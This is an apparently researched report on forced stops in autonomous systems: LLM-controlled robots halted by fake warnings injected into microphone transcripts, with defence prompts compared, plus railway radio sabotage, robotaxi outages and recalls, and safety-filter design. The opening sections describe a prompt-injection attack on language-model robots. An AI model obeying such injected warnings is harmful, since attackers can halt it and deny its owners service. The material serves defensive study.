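Steinberg and Gal studied robots in which a language model chooses the actions. These robots can follow spoken instructions and respond to shouted warnings, which is useful in an emergency, but an attacker can try to stop them with a false warning. This attack does not require the model to break any of its rules, because it should normally stop for a warning.

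The experiment used a simulated household robot. At each decision, the model received an image of the scene, the current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the robot's microphone picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions, which included stopping, alerting a person and merely acknowledging a message. The attacker could add a short warning to the transcript but could not change anything else.

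The researchers tested four models that can process images as well as text: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5-38B. They gave each model seven sets of instructions, or prompts. Six of these were defences. The paper also counts the seventh as a defence, although it is the ordinary prompt without any protection.

The table shows how the four models responded on average to the five most effective warnings, based on the published results. "Any disruption" includes complete stops, needless alerts to people and acknowledgements in place of a useful action.

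| What the prompt told the model | Full stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about false warnings | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Be careful, but never stop because of audio alone | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Work through a list of checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore all warnings from audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
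| Wait for several consistent warnings | 9.1% | 40.9% |

Against the strongest warnings, the best defence reduced full stops by 87% but overall disruption by only 43%. Many of the robots that no longer stopped called a person or acknowledged the warning instead of continuing with their task. Across all the warnings tested, unprotected models stopped between 9.6% and 40.4% of the time.

The averages also obscure large differences between models. When prompted to ignore audio, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of cases but acknowledged the warning in another 88%, for a total disruption of 98%. Under three of the other defences, its total was 100%. Comparing warnings with the camera image helped the other models but raised full stops from 45% to 71% for InternVL3.5. A company therefore could not assume that a prompt tested on one model would work on another.

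The attack does not account for all of the 98%, because Qwen3-VL often produced such responses when nobody was attacking it. The paper attributes 31.5 percentage points to the attack, which implies a disruption rate of 66.5% without it. But the paper also gives 59.8% as the highest rate without an attack for this model, so the attack's exact contribution is unclear. An acknowledgement is also much less disruptive than a stop. It takes up one of the simulated robot's actions, but a real robot might be able to acknowledge a message while it keeps moving.

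Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but do not remove it. This fits the results for Qwen3-VL but not for Gemini-3-Flash, whose total disruption fell from 77% to 5% with a prompt to ignore audio. The prompt protected this model's availability, but it may have reduced safety.

### What ignoring false warnings costs

Prompting the robot to ignore warnings also makes it ignore real ones. Under the most sceptical prompt, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano to 0.6%.

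These rates are alarming, but they do not show how much safety the prompt removed, because the paper gives no corresponding rate for the unprotected models. To take two hypothetical figures, if those models responded to 90% of genuine hazards, the prompt lowered the response rate by at least 83 percentage points. If they responded to only 10%, they were already nearly useless as a safety measure, and the prompt could not have made them much worse. Judging whether the trade-off is worthwhile requires both the missing rate and the reduction in false stops.

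A trade-off is still likely, because a false warning and a real one can produce exactly the same transcript, and a model with no other information must treat them alike. A monitor with too few trustworthy sensors has the same problem, and better reasoning does not solve it in either case. The camera sometimes helps, but many hazards are invisible to it.

Removing the model's safety training does not help. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training largely undone, and it stopped for 14.5% of the false warnings, compared with 13.8% for the original. It was also much less useful, with disruption rates of 65% to 95% even without an attack. Steinberg and Gal infer that, at least in this model, the weakness comes mainly from the general tendency to follow instructions.

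### Separating trusted from untrusted channels

Steinberg and Gal argue that designers should solve the problem before the text reaches the language model. A transcript cannot prove who spoke, so telling the model to accept only registered voices achieves little. The speech-recognition system has the recording and could check the speaker. Similarly, a model without access to the motor's temperature sensor cannot verify a warning about the motor.

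They recommend treating audio as untrusted and not leaving safety-critical decisions to the language model alone. Possible measures are

- checking the speaker's voice during speech recognition,
- hardware that blocks dangerous movements,
- a separate safety classifier that is not a language model.

They tested none of these, but they did compare ways of delivering the messages. In one, the operator gave instructions by text, separately from the audio. Across all warnings and prompts, full stops occurred in 2.2% to 3.9% of cases with text instructions and 4.9% to 14.0% with audio instructions, depending on the model. This seems to support separation, but the paper describes the text condition inconsistently. In one place the false warning still arrives as audio, and in another it is part of the operator's text. Only the first version would test the effect of separating trusted from untrusted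 messages.

Labelling each audio message as coming from a verified or an unknown speaker reduced full stops from 11.8% to 4.9% for InternVL3.5 but slightly increased them for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL. The label is of limited use because the model can disregard it.

Checking voices would also create a trade-off. If the robot obeys only registered speakers, it misses the warning of a visitor who notices a fire in the warehouse. But if it also obeys strangers, any of them can stop it.

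Others have reached similar conclusions about keeping safety decisions out of the language model. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez calls for protection that works even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends runtime assurance and hardware safeguards to block unsafe commands. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, researcher Alexander Robey says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots, but AI-enabled ones need a more layered approach.

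An independent brake would make the trade-off less severe. If the warehouse robot's lidar already stops it for people in its path, the language model can ignore shouts about collisions, and the robot misses only warnings about dangers that its sensors cannot detect. But anyone can still force a fallback by stepping in front of the lidar, which triggers the brake.

### What the two studies show about cautious design

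In the PlanFuzz tests, the planner had the exact position of every object and still stopped. A better rule could therefore let the car continue, in principle without making it less safe. Steinberg and Gal's robots lacked the information they needed, so no rule for interpreting the transcript could be right every time. Until the robots have better evidence, their designers have to choose between false stops and missed warnings.

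Even for PlanFuzz, deciding which rule is better takes some judgement. A stationary object outside the lane is clearly no reason to stop forever. A pedestrian standing near a crossing is a less clear case, because they may be about to step out. Some caution is reasonable there, and the flaw is mainly that it continues indefinitely.

The two kinds of system also differ in how easily engineers can repair them. Apollo and Autoware follow written rules, so developers can find the line that caused a stop, change it and repeat the test. Changing a prompt is quicker, but the effect on each model is hard to predict.

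Neither study shows how often such attacks would succeed in practice. PlanFuzz searches for flaws, so the nine it found do not give a failure rate, and it cannot prove that there are no others. It also covered only open-source software. Wan and colleagues mention commercial robotaxis that got stuck in similar ways but could not establish the causes. Steinberg and Gal do report rates, but only for warnings that they chose themselves. Their simulated robot never moved, and they tested only single decisions and four-turn conversations.

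Much of the harm from a forced stop depends on factors that neither simulation included. A stop is a nuisance if a worker can restart the robot in ten seconds, but a serious problem if an entire fleet has to wait for one remote operator. On a road, the harm also depends on whether the driver behind is paying attention.

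## Forced and unnecessary stops in service: trains and driverless taxis

Trains and driverless taxis have stopped on real routes when nothing ahead required it, sometimes dozens at a time. People stopped vehicles on purpose in Poland and during a protest in San Francisco. US freight trains have a weakness that could let someone do the same, although the authorities know of no case. Most of the taxi stops involved no attacker, so they show the consequences of a stop and how long it can last, but not how easily an adversary could provoke one.

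### Poland's emergency-stop radio

Polish trains stop when they receive an emergency signal by radio. In August 2023, someone sent the signal when there was no emergency. *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (The Record, 2023) cites the railway's infrastructure operator as saying that the attack halted 20 trains and paralysed traffic for hours. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, put the number at dozens of trains over several days. The senders also broadcast the Russian anthem and parts of a speech by Vladimir Putin, and a senior security official said the sabotage was allegedly in support of Russia. Police arrested two Polish men.

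The operator said that passengers were never in danger and that only the timetable suffered. That makes this an unusually clear forced fallback.

CERT Polska explained that anyone could send the command because the system is old, fully analogue and designed to let any train or trackside post stop every train within a small radius. It has no authentication, so a saboteur's signal stops trains just as a signaller's does. The small radius limits the disruption one signal can cause, but it doesn't prevent someone from sending another.

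Poland had promised to upgrade its railways by 2025, mostly with mobile radios that encrypt and authenticate their messages. Any train that still responds to the old signal remains vulnerable to the old attack, however many others have new radios.

### Why an emergency command is hard to protect

Authentication would have kept the saboteurs out, but it could also block a real emergency warning. A driver who sees a lorry stuck on a level crossing has seconds to warn trains whose numbers and operators they may not know. The warning fails if the driver's radio has an expired key or the approaching train's company uses a different system.

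Suppose, as an illustration, that a railway has 200 genuine emergency stops a year and that authentication wrongly rejects one in a thousand. The railway then loses one genuine stop every five years. If that stop would have prevented a collision between two passenger trains, a few weekends of sabotage would have done less harm. If authentication rejects only one in a million, the railway loses a genuine stop every 5,000 years, and the objection nearly disappears. The railway must still pay to fit every train and post with equipment that reliable and to keep its keys up to date.

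### The weakness in US end-of-train devices

Long freight trains in the United States carry a device on the last wagon that sends information to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on a signal from the locomotive. On July 10, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed that the link between the device and the locomotive does not properly authenticate commands. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

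The weakness is listed as CVE-2025-1727. CISA scored its severity at 7.2 out of 10 on the current version of the standard scale and 8.1 on the previous one. NIST's *CVE-2025-1727 Detail* (2025), the entry in the national vulnerability database, still showed the 7.2 after its last change in April 2026. These scores measure how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how likely anyone is to attempt one. When CISA last updated its advisory, in September 2025, it knew of no public exploitation and noted that the attack can't be carried out over the internet.

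A false stop signal in Poland could at worst leave a train standing. Here the same weakness can force a fallback, but it also threatens safety because the brakes could fail.

The people involved disagree about how long the industry knew and how much it mattered. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* gives the account of Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits. Smith found the problem in 2012 and spent years trying to get the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the standard, to fix it. The association wanted proof from real trains rather than a laboratory, which Smith thought would be hard to get because of what might happen. After a magazine published the findings in 2016, the association called the article inaccurate. Eric Reuter, the second researcher, found the weakness independently in 2018. Smith later learned that someone had already reported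 it to the association in 2005.

Chris Butera, a CISA official, told SecurityWeek that the rail sector had understood and monitored the problem for over a decade. Smith says an attacker could shut down the entire national railway, but Butera says an attack requires access to the tracks, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes a widespread one less feasible. Both could be partly right, because stopping one train at one place is much easier than stopping a continent's freight. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of how feasible either would be.

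Roughly 45,000 devices at the rear of trains and 25,000 in locomotives need an upgrade, which the industry expected to begin in 2026. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says that no software fix is planned for existing devices and that the long-term solution is new equipment with a new protocol. The weakness will therefore remain until railways replace the devices, which would take seven years at an illustrative rate of 10,000 a year.

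The Polish dilemma is much milder for the US railways, because a rear device needs to obey only its own locomotive and no one else has a good reason to send it a command. Authentication is hard to add because several manufacturers build to one standard, and Butera points out that a fix has to change that standard. The railways would mainly have to spend money and time on authentication, which should reduce safety only slightly.

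### Protesters and a power cut in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco used traffic cones to immobilise driverless taxis operated by Waymo and Cruise. They were protesting against the companies' plans to expand, and their only aim was to stop the taxis. They did not need to break into any software, because the cars stopped as a precaution. As with the Polish trains, this was deliberate denial of service, but on a far smaller scale and with a visible cause.

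Two years later, many more taxis stopped in the same city without anyone trying to stop them. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars stopped during rides and that videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

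Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that requests for remote confirmation delayed the company's cars. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the driving rules require, but it sometimes first sends a request for a person at the company to confirm that going ahead is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

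A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, the staff keep up and cars wait only seconds. If 15 arrive each minute, less than twice as many, the queue grows by 5 every minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

A company that staffs for independent requests, such as one from a car at an odd junction, can easily have too few people during a power cut, when every car in the area has the same reason to request help at the same time. Stopped cars can also block each other, as some robotaxis did according to a post at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Staff may therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate problem.

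Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. Its remedy for needless stops was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible because it gives the car better evidence instead of loosening the rule, but the car's decision then depends on that information being right.

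The company did not publish how many requests the cars made, how many cars stopped or for how long. Without those numbers, 7,000 successful crossings are hard to interpret. If another 70 attempts ended in a long wait, the check failed about 1% of the time and the publicity was too harsh. If another 700 did, it failed about 9% of the time and the city had good reason to complain.

### Wuhan: a whole fleet at once

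The largest of these stoppages happened on the evening of March 31, 2026, when taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China, and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 vehicles, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026).

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose taxi had stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. A trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of heavy passing traffic. Nobody was injured, but online videos showed that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the taxis, a danger Wan and colleagues had warned about.

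The cause is still uncertain, and in early September Baidu had still not published it or said what it had changed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central computers than that the driving software had failed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported an unnamed industry insider's suggestion that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. Both could be right, since a self-check might detect a lost connection. If so, each car followed its own rule correctly, and the problem was that a hundred cars had a rule with the same trigger. This is a guess, because neither explanation has been confirmed.

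Zhu also argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over. The interviewed passenger's taxi eventually left the main carriageway, after the car's emergency help system responded. At least that car could still move, so its long wait in a traffic lane looks more like a poor choice of fallback than a physical necessity.

The stoppage lasted hours for passengers but months for Baidu. China suspended new permits for autonomous driving, and the Wuhan service stopped during the investigation, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Authorisations resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), and in August people in some outer districts of Wuhan could order a driverless taxi again. Designers who estimate the harm of a false alarm from the time it takes to restart the vehicle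 would miss nearly all of this disruption.

### The July 2026 gridlock

Waymo taxis stopped again in San Francisco after the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, this time in traffic that was already jammed. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes cars that had not moved for up to 20 minutes and others that had apparently run out of battery and stopped in the road. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear them.

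This account rests on news reports and videos. It is weak evidence about monitors because an empty battery stops a car regardless of its software, and human drivers were stuck in the same jam. But it does show another problem with assuming that a stopped vehicle stays safe indefinitely. An electric taxi that waits with its computers running drains its battery, and once the battery is empty, the taxi cannot pull over even if instructed to.

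### When the complaint was that cars did not stop

Regulators have also had the opposite problem with Waymo. The clearest example is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In autumn 2025, the feature led to the following mistake:

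1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software decided that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to clear the way while children could still have been crossing.

The feature already existed, but the mistake appeared only after a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. In the new software, remaining stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way.

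During the power cut, San Francisco wanted cars that never blocked anyone, but here the same goal led cars to pass school buses. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the update meant to correct this had failed, because most of the violations it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

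Another recall, in May 2026, concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane it could not cross.

The most persistent problem was closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the first half of this problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Much of *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) comes from the later recall report.

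| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo then restricted freeway driving |
| June 25 | Waymo began to resume freeway driving with new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane events |
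| November 6 | Waymo updated the software again to reduce such entries |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed |
| November 11 | California barred Waymo from its freeways |

Waymo said that in the spring events the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Fixing the first fault requires better perception, which need not cause extra stops. With the second, a car recognises the zone but enters it to avoid another hazard. Fixing that means giving the other hazard less priority, which could leave the car more exposed to it. The June software was meant to fix both faults, and it also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

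California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after the three entries on November 9 and a second incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all its other markets, although the order covered only California.

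*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. This prevented the dangerous entries, but also every freeway trip that would have gone well.

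The second recall concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6. A person would probably remember the raised hand for a few seconds. It is hard to decide how long a car should keep acting on the signal, because a car waiting for a signal it cannot see may block the junction.

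Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what should happen if the person directing traffic is not a police officer. The problem is the same as with the Polish radio. A hand signal has no authentication and has to work for any officer or road worker, so a car that obeys it reliably will also obey an impostor. Rolling roadblocks pose a similar difficulty. Hogan explains that a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Software that has not learned this custom could misclassify the patrol car as a slow vehicle with room to pass.

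### What the operators have not published

A single fleet can be too cautious at dark traffic lights and too bold at road cones in the same year, because different parts of the software may handle the two situations. The dates of the Waymo cases do not fit a single setting that was too cautious and then, after complaints about the power cut, was made too bold. The school bus mistake came before the power cut, and Waymo attributed it in its filings to a change in how the software predicts other vehicles.

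None of these accounts identifies which component caused the stop. A car may wait at a dark junction because of a separate runtime monitor, a cautious planner or a rule about when to ask for help, and an engineer would fix each differently. Researchers could trace the PlanFuzz flaws to particular lines of code because the planners were open source, but nobody outside Waymo or Baidu can do this for those companies' taxis.

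The official evidence is also lopsided. Recall reports give dates, vehicle counts and a stated cause for the Waymo cars that moved when they should have stopped. The evidence on needless stops comes from a company blog post, some videos and the press. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure doesn't count stopped taxis that nobody hits. A fair comparison of the two kinds of error would need the number of needless stops per million kilometres, how long each one lasted and what it blocked.

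## How interventions are ranked and combined

Waymo resolved a conflict between two reasonable rules when it changed its software to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. Most vehicles have several such rules and several components that enforce them, and eventually two of these will require different actions. Designers can rank the interventions in a fixed order, set hard constraints that no command may break, or give each requirement a weight and accept a compromise. Their choice affects whether safety, security or performance gets lower priority when they conflict.

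### A fixed ranking under attack

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested a fixed ranking on OpenPilot, open-source software that steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. In a simulator, they falsified the distance to the car ahead, the curve that the software wanted to follow, or both. Three protections could intervene:

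- automatic emergency braking, which had the highest priority,
- a simulated driver, who braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning sign appeared,
- a range check, which had the lowest priority and blocked commands outside fixed limits, such as braking harder than 3.5 metres per second squared.

The researchers ran each combination 360 times, or 120 times for each kind of attack. Without any protection, every run ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. These are the shares of accidents that the protections prevented:

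| Active protections | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver, range check | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, range check, braking with falsified data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, range check, braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |
| Braking with falsified data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |

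The source of the data mattered far more than the ranking in protecting against false distances. The braking system divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed to get the time to a collision. Suppose the car is driving at 22 metres per second, 20 metres behind another car, and closing at 9 metres per second. The time to a collision is 2.2 seconds, and the system should brake fully. If a false reading adds 40 metres, the calculated time rises to 6.7 seconds. The system starts braking only below 5.8 seconds at this speed, so it does not brake, even though it has top priority.

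When both attacks were used together, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but only about half were prevented with all three protections active. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ranking, which let emergency braking override the driver. Most of the remaining accidents were lane departures, which steering prevents better than braking.

Their table doesn't support this explanation. The rate fell to 38.33% when they added only the range check, then rose by 12 to 13 percentage points when they also added emergency braking. They never tested the driver and emergency braking without the range check, so the experiment cannot show whether giving braking priority did any harm.

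It is also unclear why the range check would be harmful. With the check, lane departures rose from 22.50% to 54.17% of runs, while the share with a forward collision hardly changed. The check may also have blocked some of the driver's corrections, but then it should have caused similar trouble when only the curve was false, and there the rate fell by just 2.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop, although the 120 runs are only 12 situations repeated ten times each.

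A single fixed order would probably be wrong for some attacks, because the better protection depends on both the type of attack and how quickly the driver reacts. When an attack falsified only the curve, a driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.50% of accidents, compared with 40.83% for emergency braking with its own sensor. A driver who took 3.5 seconds to react did no better than emergency braking. When an attack falsified only the distance, emergency braking prevented every accident, while even the fastest driver prevented only 53.33%.

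Another intervention tested was a learned model that received correct sensor data and took over the controls when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. When the attack falsified distances, the model cut forward collisions from 82.50% of runs to 1.67%, but lane departures rose from 17.50% to 65.83%.

### Protections that work alone but fail together

Two protections can also defeat each other even when each works as intended. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) studies this in Android apps. An *enforcer* is a monitor that corrects a program's actions when they would break a rule. One Android rule requires an app to stop its media player when the user leaves the screen, and another requires it to release the player so that other apps can use it. The researchers wrote an enforcer for each rule that performs the required action if the app does not.

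Each enforcer works correctly on its own, but when both are active, they respond to the same event in an unpredictable order. If one releases the player first, the other tries to stop a player that the app no longer holds, and the app crashes. The researchers wrote 25 enforcers for ten of Android's programming interfaces and found interference in five of them. When they reproduced these cases on a real device, the app crashed every time.

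A ranking that always put stopping before releasing would solve this particular conflict. But Riganelli and colleagues give three reasons why priorities are not enough in general:

- An enforcer may need to act more than once. If it takes the microphone away from a paused app, it must also give it back later, and a higher-ranked enforcer might block the second action.
- Enforcers can interfere without responding to the same event. Releasing the media recorder also releases the microphone, which another enforcer may be managing.
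- A priority rule takes effect only when the conflict occurs, which is late to discover that two protections are incompatible.

One recommendation is to check beforehand whether the enforcers can run together. Each enforcer is described as a state machine and combined with models of the app and its resources. A program then searches all possible sequences of events for a broken rule or a deadlock. In the camera example, the search showed that four enforcers could not run together but two of them could. The method does not cover timing. This would matter a great deal in a vehicle, where the harm from disconnecting a lidar at the wrong moment depends on the speed.

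Aircraft designers face a similar choice between one integrated protection system and several separate ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that accounts for both the ground and other aircraft. Before choosing a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft, it rules out any that would cause a collision with the ground. It finds better solutions than two separate systems could, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

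The alternative is to keep the monitors separate and have a decision module respond to the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can then verify and upgrade each monitor separately, although the decision module becomes harder to verify. Such a system might enter prohibited airspace to avoid hitting the ground. That is usually the right choice if the ground warning is real, but an attacker who can fake the warning could exploit the ranking to force the aircraft into that airspace.

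### What the standards require

Safety and cybersecurity standards mostly call for engineers to find such conflicts during design, and leave the resolution to them. IEC TR 63069, a technical report on combining functional safety and security in industrial automation, gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. Its guiding principles are that security measures should protect safety functions, safety functions should not undermine security measures, and the two should be compatible.

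ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, requires cybersecurity engineers to communicate with related disciplines, such as functional safety. It also requires manufacturers to rate the damage an attack could cause in four separate categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A forced stop would count as operational damage because the car is unavailable, and possibly as safety damage too if it happens on a motorway. A purely safety-based analysis could overlook the operational damage. But separate ratings do not determine what a monitor should do when preventing one kind of damage makes another more likely.

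The ASTM standard F3269, which covers runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, includes a design with several recovery functions and a switch that selects between them. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the best way to design such a system is still an open research question.

### How a safety filter chooses a command

A safety filter adjusts the requested command instead of switching controllers. For a robot driving straight ahead, it solves

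minimise (*v* − *v*_requested)², subject to the safety constraint

where *v* is the speed it sends to the motors. If the requested speed already satisfies the constraint, the result is the requested speed.

The constraint usually comes from a *barrier function*, a quantity that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Here it can be *d* − *d*_min, the distance to a person minus the smallest distance allowed. The constraint limits how fast this quantity may shrink, and the limit gets stricter near the boundary. If the person is standing still and the robot is driving towards them, the condition is

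*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*_min)

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that *α* is 1 per second, the person is 1.5 metres away and the smallest distance allowed is 0.5 metres. The speed limit is then 1.0 metre per second. A request for 0.7 passes unchanged, and a request for 1.4 becomes 1.0. As the robot approaches, the limit falls in proportion to the distance left before the 0.5-metre boundary. If the robot always drives at the limit, that distance shrinks from 1.0 metre to 0.37 metres after one second and 0.05 metres after three, but never reaches zero.

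A larger *α* lets the robot drive faster for longer but requires harder braking. With *α* at 2, the limit in the example would be 2.0 metres per second, so the request for 1.4 would pass. But to stay within the limit as it falls, the robot has to slow down at a rate of *α* × *v*. At 1 metre per second, an *α* of 1 requires braking at 1 metre per second squared, which the warehouse robot's brakes can just manage. An *α* of 2 requires 2 metres per second squared, which is too much for them. Designers therefore have to choose *α* to suit the brakes, as they choose trigger margins for a switching monitor.

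This condition assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If the controller commands acceleration instead, the command does not affect the distance immediately, so the barrier function has to include the speed. Hobbs and colleagues use a function equivalent to 2*d* − *v*², which is positive exactly when the warehouse robot can still brake in time. In their simulations, filters were slightly more cautious than switching monitors, because the term with *α* restricts the machine before it reaches the boundary.

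Security affects the speed limit through the measured distance. If an attacker could have shifted the measured position by up to 0.4 metres, the person might be only 1.1 metres away, so the limit becomes 1 × (1.5 − 0.4 − 0.5), or 0.6 metres per second. The robot loses 40% of its permitted speed even if nobody is attacking it.

### Which requirement yields

Suppose the warehouse also requires a minimum speed of 0.8 metres per second so that the robot clears a junction in time. No speed is both at most 0.6 and at least 0.8, so the filter has no solution and returns no command.

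A common remedy is a *slack variable*, an amount by which the filter may break a requirement in return for a penalty. The filter's designer decides which requirements get one. The results below assume that the filter first minimizes the penalty and only then the difference from the requested speed of 1.4.

| Requirement with slack | Speed | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | 0.6 m/s | It is 0.2 m/s too slow for the junction |
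| Allowance for a false position | 0.8 m/s | It can tolerate a shift of only 0.2 m, not 0.4 m |
| Both, with equal penalties | 0.7 m/s | It is 0.1 m/s too slow and can tolerate a shift of only 0.3 m |

The first row sacrifices performance and the second sacrifices security. If the measured position is correct, 0.8 metres per second is still safe. If an attacker has shifted that position by the full 0.4 metres, the robot is driving 0.2 metres per second too fast and would enter the person's keep-out zone after 0.75 seconds at that speed. The third row violates both requirements slightly, a compromise that might achieve nothing if the robot still misses the junction.

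In this case, the limit should take priority over the minimum speed. Even without an attacker, the limit would fall below 0.8 once the person was less than 1.3 metres away, so a robot that had to keep to its minimum speed would eventually enter the zone. The answer could be different for an aeroplane, which stalls if it flies too slowly. Its minimum speed is a safety requirement, although it looks the same in the formula.

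Many filters combine the penalty and the distance from the requested command in a single calculation, which makes the result harder to predict. Suppose only the position allowance has a slack *s*, with weight *w*. The filter then minimises

(*v* − 1.4)² + *w* × *s*²

With *v* = 0.6 + *s*, the best slack is 0.8/(1 + *w*), as long as the speed stays above the minimum. If *w* is 1, the slack is 0.4 and the robot drives at 1.0 metre per second, although 0.8 would be enough for the junction. The filter gives up twice as much protection as the conflict requires because the request for 1.4 still raises the speed. The speed settles at 0.8 only if *w* is 3 or more.

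The command can also exceed the limit, though by less, when there is no conflict. In the original example, with a limit of 1.0 metres per second and a request for 1.4, a weight of 99 gives 1.004 and a weight of 1 gives 1.2. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out more generally that a positive slack does not prove that no safe command existed, and that the safety guarantee applies only while the slack is zero. *Power System CBFs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for electricity networks, where the filter enforces the constraint exactly only as the weight approaches infinity.

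Designers sometimes use this effect deliberately. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a filter for self-driving cars with a penalty that favours performance when small and safety when large. A supervising component also uses the slack as a signal for managing this balance. This is more flexible than a hard constraint, but how much safety the car may trade for speed now depends on a single number.

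*Not an Accident* (2026) describes a two-stage alternative for humanoid robots, which may have to satisfy many safety constraints at once. The filter first finds the smallest violation that makes a command possible, then selects the permitted command closest to the request. It therefore doesn't accept a larger violation to improve performance. Designers still have to decide how to compare violations of different safety constraints.

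### Why stopping resolves so many conflicts

Slack is often unnecessary if the robot is allowed to stop. In *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026), if the robots start in a permitted state, a speed of zero satisfies every constraint, so the filter always has a solution. The safety proof in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) also relies on a zero input satisfying all three constraints.

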